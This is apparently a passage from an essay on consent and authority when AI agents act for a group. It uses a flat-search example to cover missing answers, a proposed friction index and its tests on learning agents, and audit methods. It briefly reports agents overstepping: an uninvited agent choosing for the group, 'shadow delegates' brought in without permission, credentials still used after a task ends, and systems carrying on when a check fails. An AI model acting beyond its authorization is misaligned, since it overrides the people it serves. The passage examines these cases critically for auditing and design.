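Unlike the register, the threat model includes what Bucci and colleagues call "subject agency state", which is whether the person behind a delegation can still approve, redirect, cancel or confirm an act at the moment the agent performs it. Suppose Ana is under sedation in hospital on the day the agent is due to sign. Her permission has not expired and she has not withdrawn it, but she is now unable to. Cancelling access works well when a definite event triggers it, such as an employee leaving a firm, but badly when someone gradually loses the ability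 to decide, because no single event triggers it and the person may be unable to do it themselves.

Whether the agent should still sign for Ana depends on what she wanted to happen in such a case. For human representatives, English law distinguishes an ordinary power of attorney, which ends when the person who granted it loses mental capacity, from a lasting one, which can continue. A register for AI agents could record which kind of authority Ana chose and when she last answered a message.

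### When someone has not answered

Emil's reply may simply be missing. Take the stakes from the previous section, with Ana at 40, Ben at 30 and Chloe at 20 in favour, Dev at 10 against, and Emil at 50. If C is the total stake of those who consent, R of those who refuse and U of those whose answers are unknown, the consenting share q lies between two bounds:

lowest q = C / (C + R + U) = 90/150 = 0.60

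highest q = (C + U) / (C + R + U) = 140/150 ≈ 0.93

Emil's missing answer counts as a refusal in the lower bound and as consent in the upper bound. Whether this difference matters depends on the rule.

| Share required | If Emil refuses | If Emil agrees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Met | Met | Rule met |
| Two thirds | Not met | Met | No verdict |
| Everyone | Not met | Not met | Rule not met, because Dev refused |

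Leaving Emil out of the calculation gives 90/100, or 0.90, which passes the two-thirds rule. This amounts to assuming that he would answer much as the others did, even though it looks neutral. Farzulla warns against that assumption when an answer may be missing because of pressure, lack of access or the size of the person's stake. Emil may be silent because he finds it hard to refuse a friend, or because the agent wrote to an address he no longer uses.

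Estimating his answer does not help much either. If the agent estimates an 80% chance that he would agree, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.86. But the true share is either 0.60 or 0.93, and only his actual consent, not a prediction of it, would make it 0.93.

The group may also be unsure how much Emil has at stake. If his stake could be anything from 20 to 80, the share lies between 0.50 and 0.94 before he answers. If he says yes, the share is above 0.91 whatever his stake, which is more than the two-thirds required. If he says no, it is between 0.50 and 0.75, a range that includes two-thirds, so the group would still have to agree on his stake. They should ask him before they argue about how much weight he deserves. Whatever the result, their vote cannot bind him to the guarantee.

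Bucci and colleagues say that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check. They recommend that systems refuse by default, with exceptions that designers have justified beforehand, such as emergency access to a building. The flat agent should therefore not attach Emil's guarantee while his answer is missing. A later auditor should record his consent as "unknown", which is more accurate than "no objection recorded" and much more accurate than "agreed".

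### An index of friction

Filling in registers takes time, so a single number that revealed missing consent would be useful. Farzulla proposed an index of friction, meaning the deadlock, delay and open conflict that arise when people have to coordinate:

F = σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α)

Here σ is how much is at stake. The information deficit ε, from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about what an affected person wants that remains after the controller receives that person's messages. Alignment α is the correlation between the controller's objectives and the person's. It is 1 if they always agree and approaches −1 as they become more opposed. The index rises with the stakes and the information deficit, and falls with alignment.

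Farzulla chose this formula because it is simple and its output rises and falls as expected, and does not claim to have derived it. A computer has checked proofs about its algebra, but the proofs cannot show that the formula describes how people or machines behave.

The index cannot detect a consent deficit, because it has no term for authorization. Suppose σ is 1, and give three possible controllers of the flat search some invented scores:

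| Who picks the flat | Did the group appoint it? | α | ε | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The former flatmate's uninvited agent | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| The agent all five appointed | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| The landlord's agent | No | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.60 |

The uninvited agent has the lowest score because its goals match the group's and it has good information about them. An auditor who investigated only high scores would therefore miss it. Farzulla acknowledges that a benevolent controller can be highly aligned with people who never appointed it.

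Averaging can hide a badly served person too. Suppose an agent's alignment is 0.9 with Ana and −0.5 with Dev, and it knows exactly what both want. Their average alignment is 0.2, which gives F = 0.83. Calculated separately for each person, F is 0.53 for Ana and 2.00 for Dev, with an average of 1.26. Averaging the alignments first therefore underestimates the friction and hides the fact that about four-fifths of it concerns Dev.

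### Tests with learning agents

The index cannot detect missing consent, but it might still have predicted friction. Farzulla tested this on simulated agents that learned to manage resources by trial and error. The main set-up works like a shared thermostat. At each step, every agent moves the setting up by one, down by one, or not at all, and the program adds the moves together. Each agent has a target temperature and loses points equal to the square of the difference between the setting and its target. If Ana's agent has a target of 18 degrees and Dev's has a target of 22, the best compromise is 20, and each loses 4 points. However well the agents learn, they cannot avoid that loss while they share one thermostat.

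Farzulla varied how similar the agents' targets were, as a stand-in for alignment, and how noisy their observations were, as a stand-in for the information deficit. Some agents learned only from their own rewards, while others trained on the team's combined reward. In a control condition, each agent had its own thermostat. Farzulla measured how far the average reward fell below zero, the score if every agent hit its target. In the stricter tests, the agents stopped learning and started from positions they had not seen in training.

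A model that estimated the effect of each factor separately predicted the shortfall better than the index did, but this alone is weak evidence against the index, because such a model has more freedom to fit the data. Stronger evidence is that the experiments contradict the way the formula combines the factors. The formula implies that poor information matters less when aims agree. If σ is 1, for example, going from perfect information to none adds 1 to F when α is 0, but only 0.5 when α is 1. In the experiments, however, noise did more harm as the agents' targets became more alike. Perhaps accurate information matters more to agents that could otherwise get nearly everything they want.

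Farzulla's paper gives the direction of these results and leaves their size to a companion study. Most of the checks were also exploratory, since Farzulla designed them after finding faults in earlier runs. These faults show how easily a measure of friction can mislead:

- An earlier version reported a U-shaped relationship between alignment and friction, and proposed replacing α with α² in the formula. But the treatment labelled as opposition had not taken account of the sign of the correlation, so it did not test opposed aims. Farzulla has withdrawn both claims.
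- Stakes seemed to matter most, but the experiment represented higher stakes by multiplying every reward. This enlarges the shortfall automatically, just as recording rent in pence makes every overpayment a hundred times larger.
- Four agents cannot all be completely opposed to one another. If every pair is equally correlated, the lowest possible correlation is −1/3, so the tests could not show whether friction soars as α approaches −1.

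One finding held in a narrower form. When agents shared a resource, those with more similar targets did better, and the estimated advantage grew as sharing increased across four levels. When agents had separate thermostats and learned only from their own rewards, similarity could make no difference on average. In the same way, whether Ana and Dev have similar tastes in furniture matters in the living room but hardly at all in their own bedrooms. This helps predict where people will disagree, but even a perfect prediction of the shortfall would not have tested consent, because nobody in the simulations authorized anything.

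### Logs, interviews and experiments

An auditor can use logs to check when the agent signed, whose credentials it used, whether the rent was within the limit, and how many minutes Ben had between the alert and the deadline. The auditor can also look for the indicators that Mateescu attaches to the conditions of legitimate delegation, such as spending limits and ways to revoke permission. But finding a stop button does not show that Ana knew about it.

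Consent can be missing even when the log looks normal. Bucci and colleagues use the term "shadow delegate" for a tool or program that an agent brings in without the person's permission. The log may record only the authorized agent's activity. In "ghost execution", an agent's credentials still work after its task is over, so every automatic check succeeds. Current systems also record that someone agreed but not why. Ana shared her payslips only to get a flat, but an auditor who doesn't know this cannot tell when the sharing should have stopped.

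Somebody has to talk to Ben to learn whether he understood that he could owe the whole rent. "Did you understand the lease?" will usually get a yes, so a better question is what happens if Dev stops paying. Chloe needs to speak to someone who does not report to her boss. These conversations should happen soon after the decision, because people who have lived in a flat for six months may no longer remember what they wanted before they moved in.

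Experiments can measure what people are reluctant to say. A provider with many customers could give a randomly chosen half of them a way to refuse without revealing who refused. If 20% of that half refuse privately, but only 5% of the customers who must refuse openly do so, then about 15% of the second group are probably going along with something they would have refused in private. The provider would not know which customers these are, so it would have to make refusing easier for everyone. Auditors could also rerun the agent's decision many times, changing only Dev's answer. If the agent picks the same flat in 98 of 100 runs whether he says yes or no, his vote makes very little difference.

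Other disagreements would remain even if the auditor knew every fact. Farzulla points out that comparing decisions just above and below a threshold can show a rule's consequences, but not whether the threshold is morally right. An audit also could not settle whose claims count, which rights others may not vote away, or whether Dev's unspoken willingness to share his payslips counted as consent.
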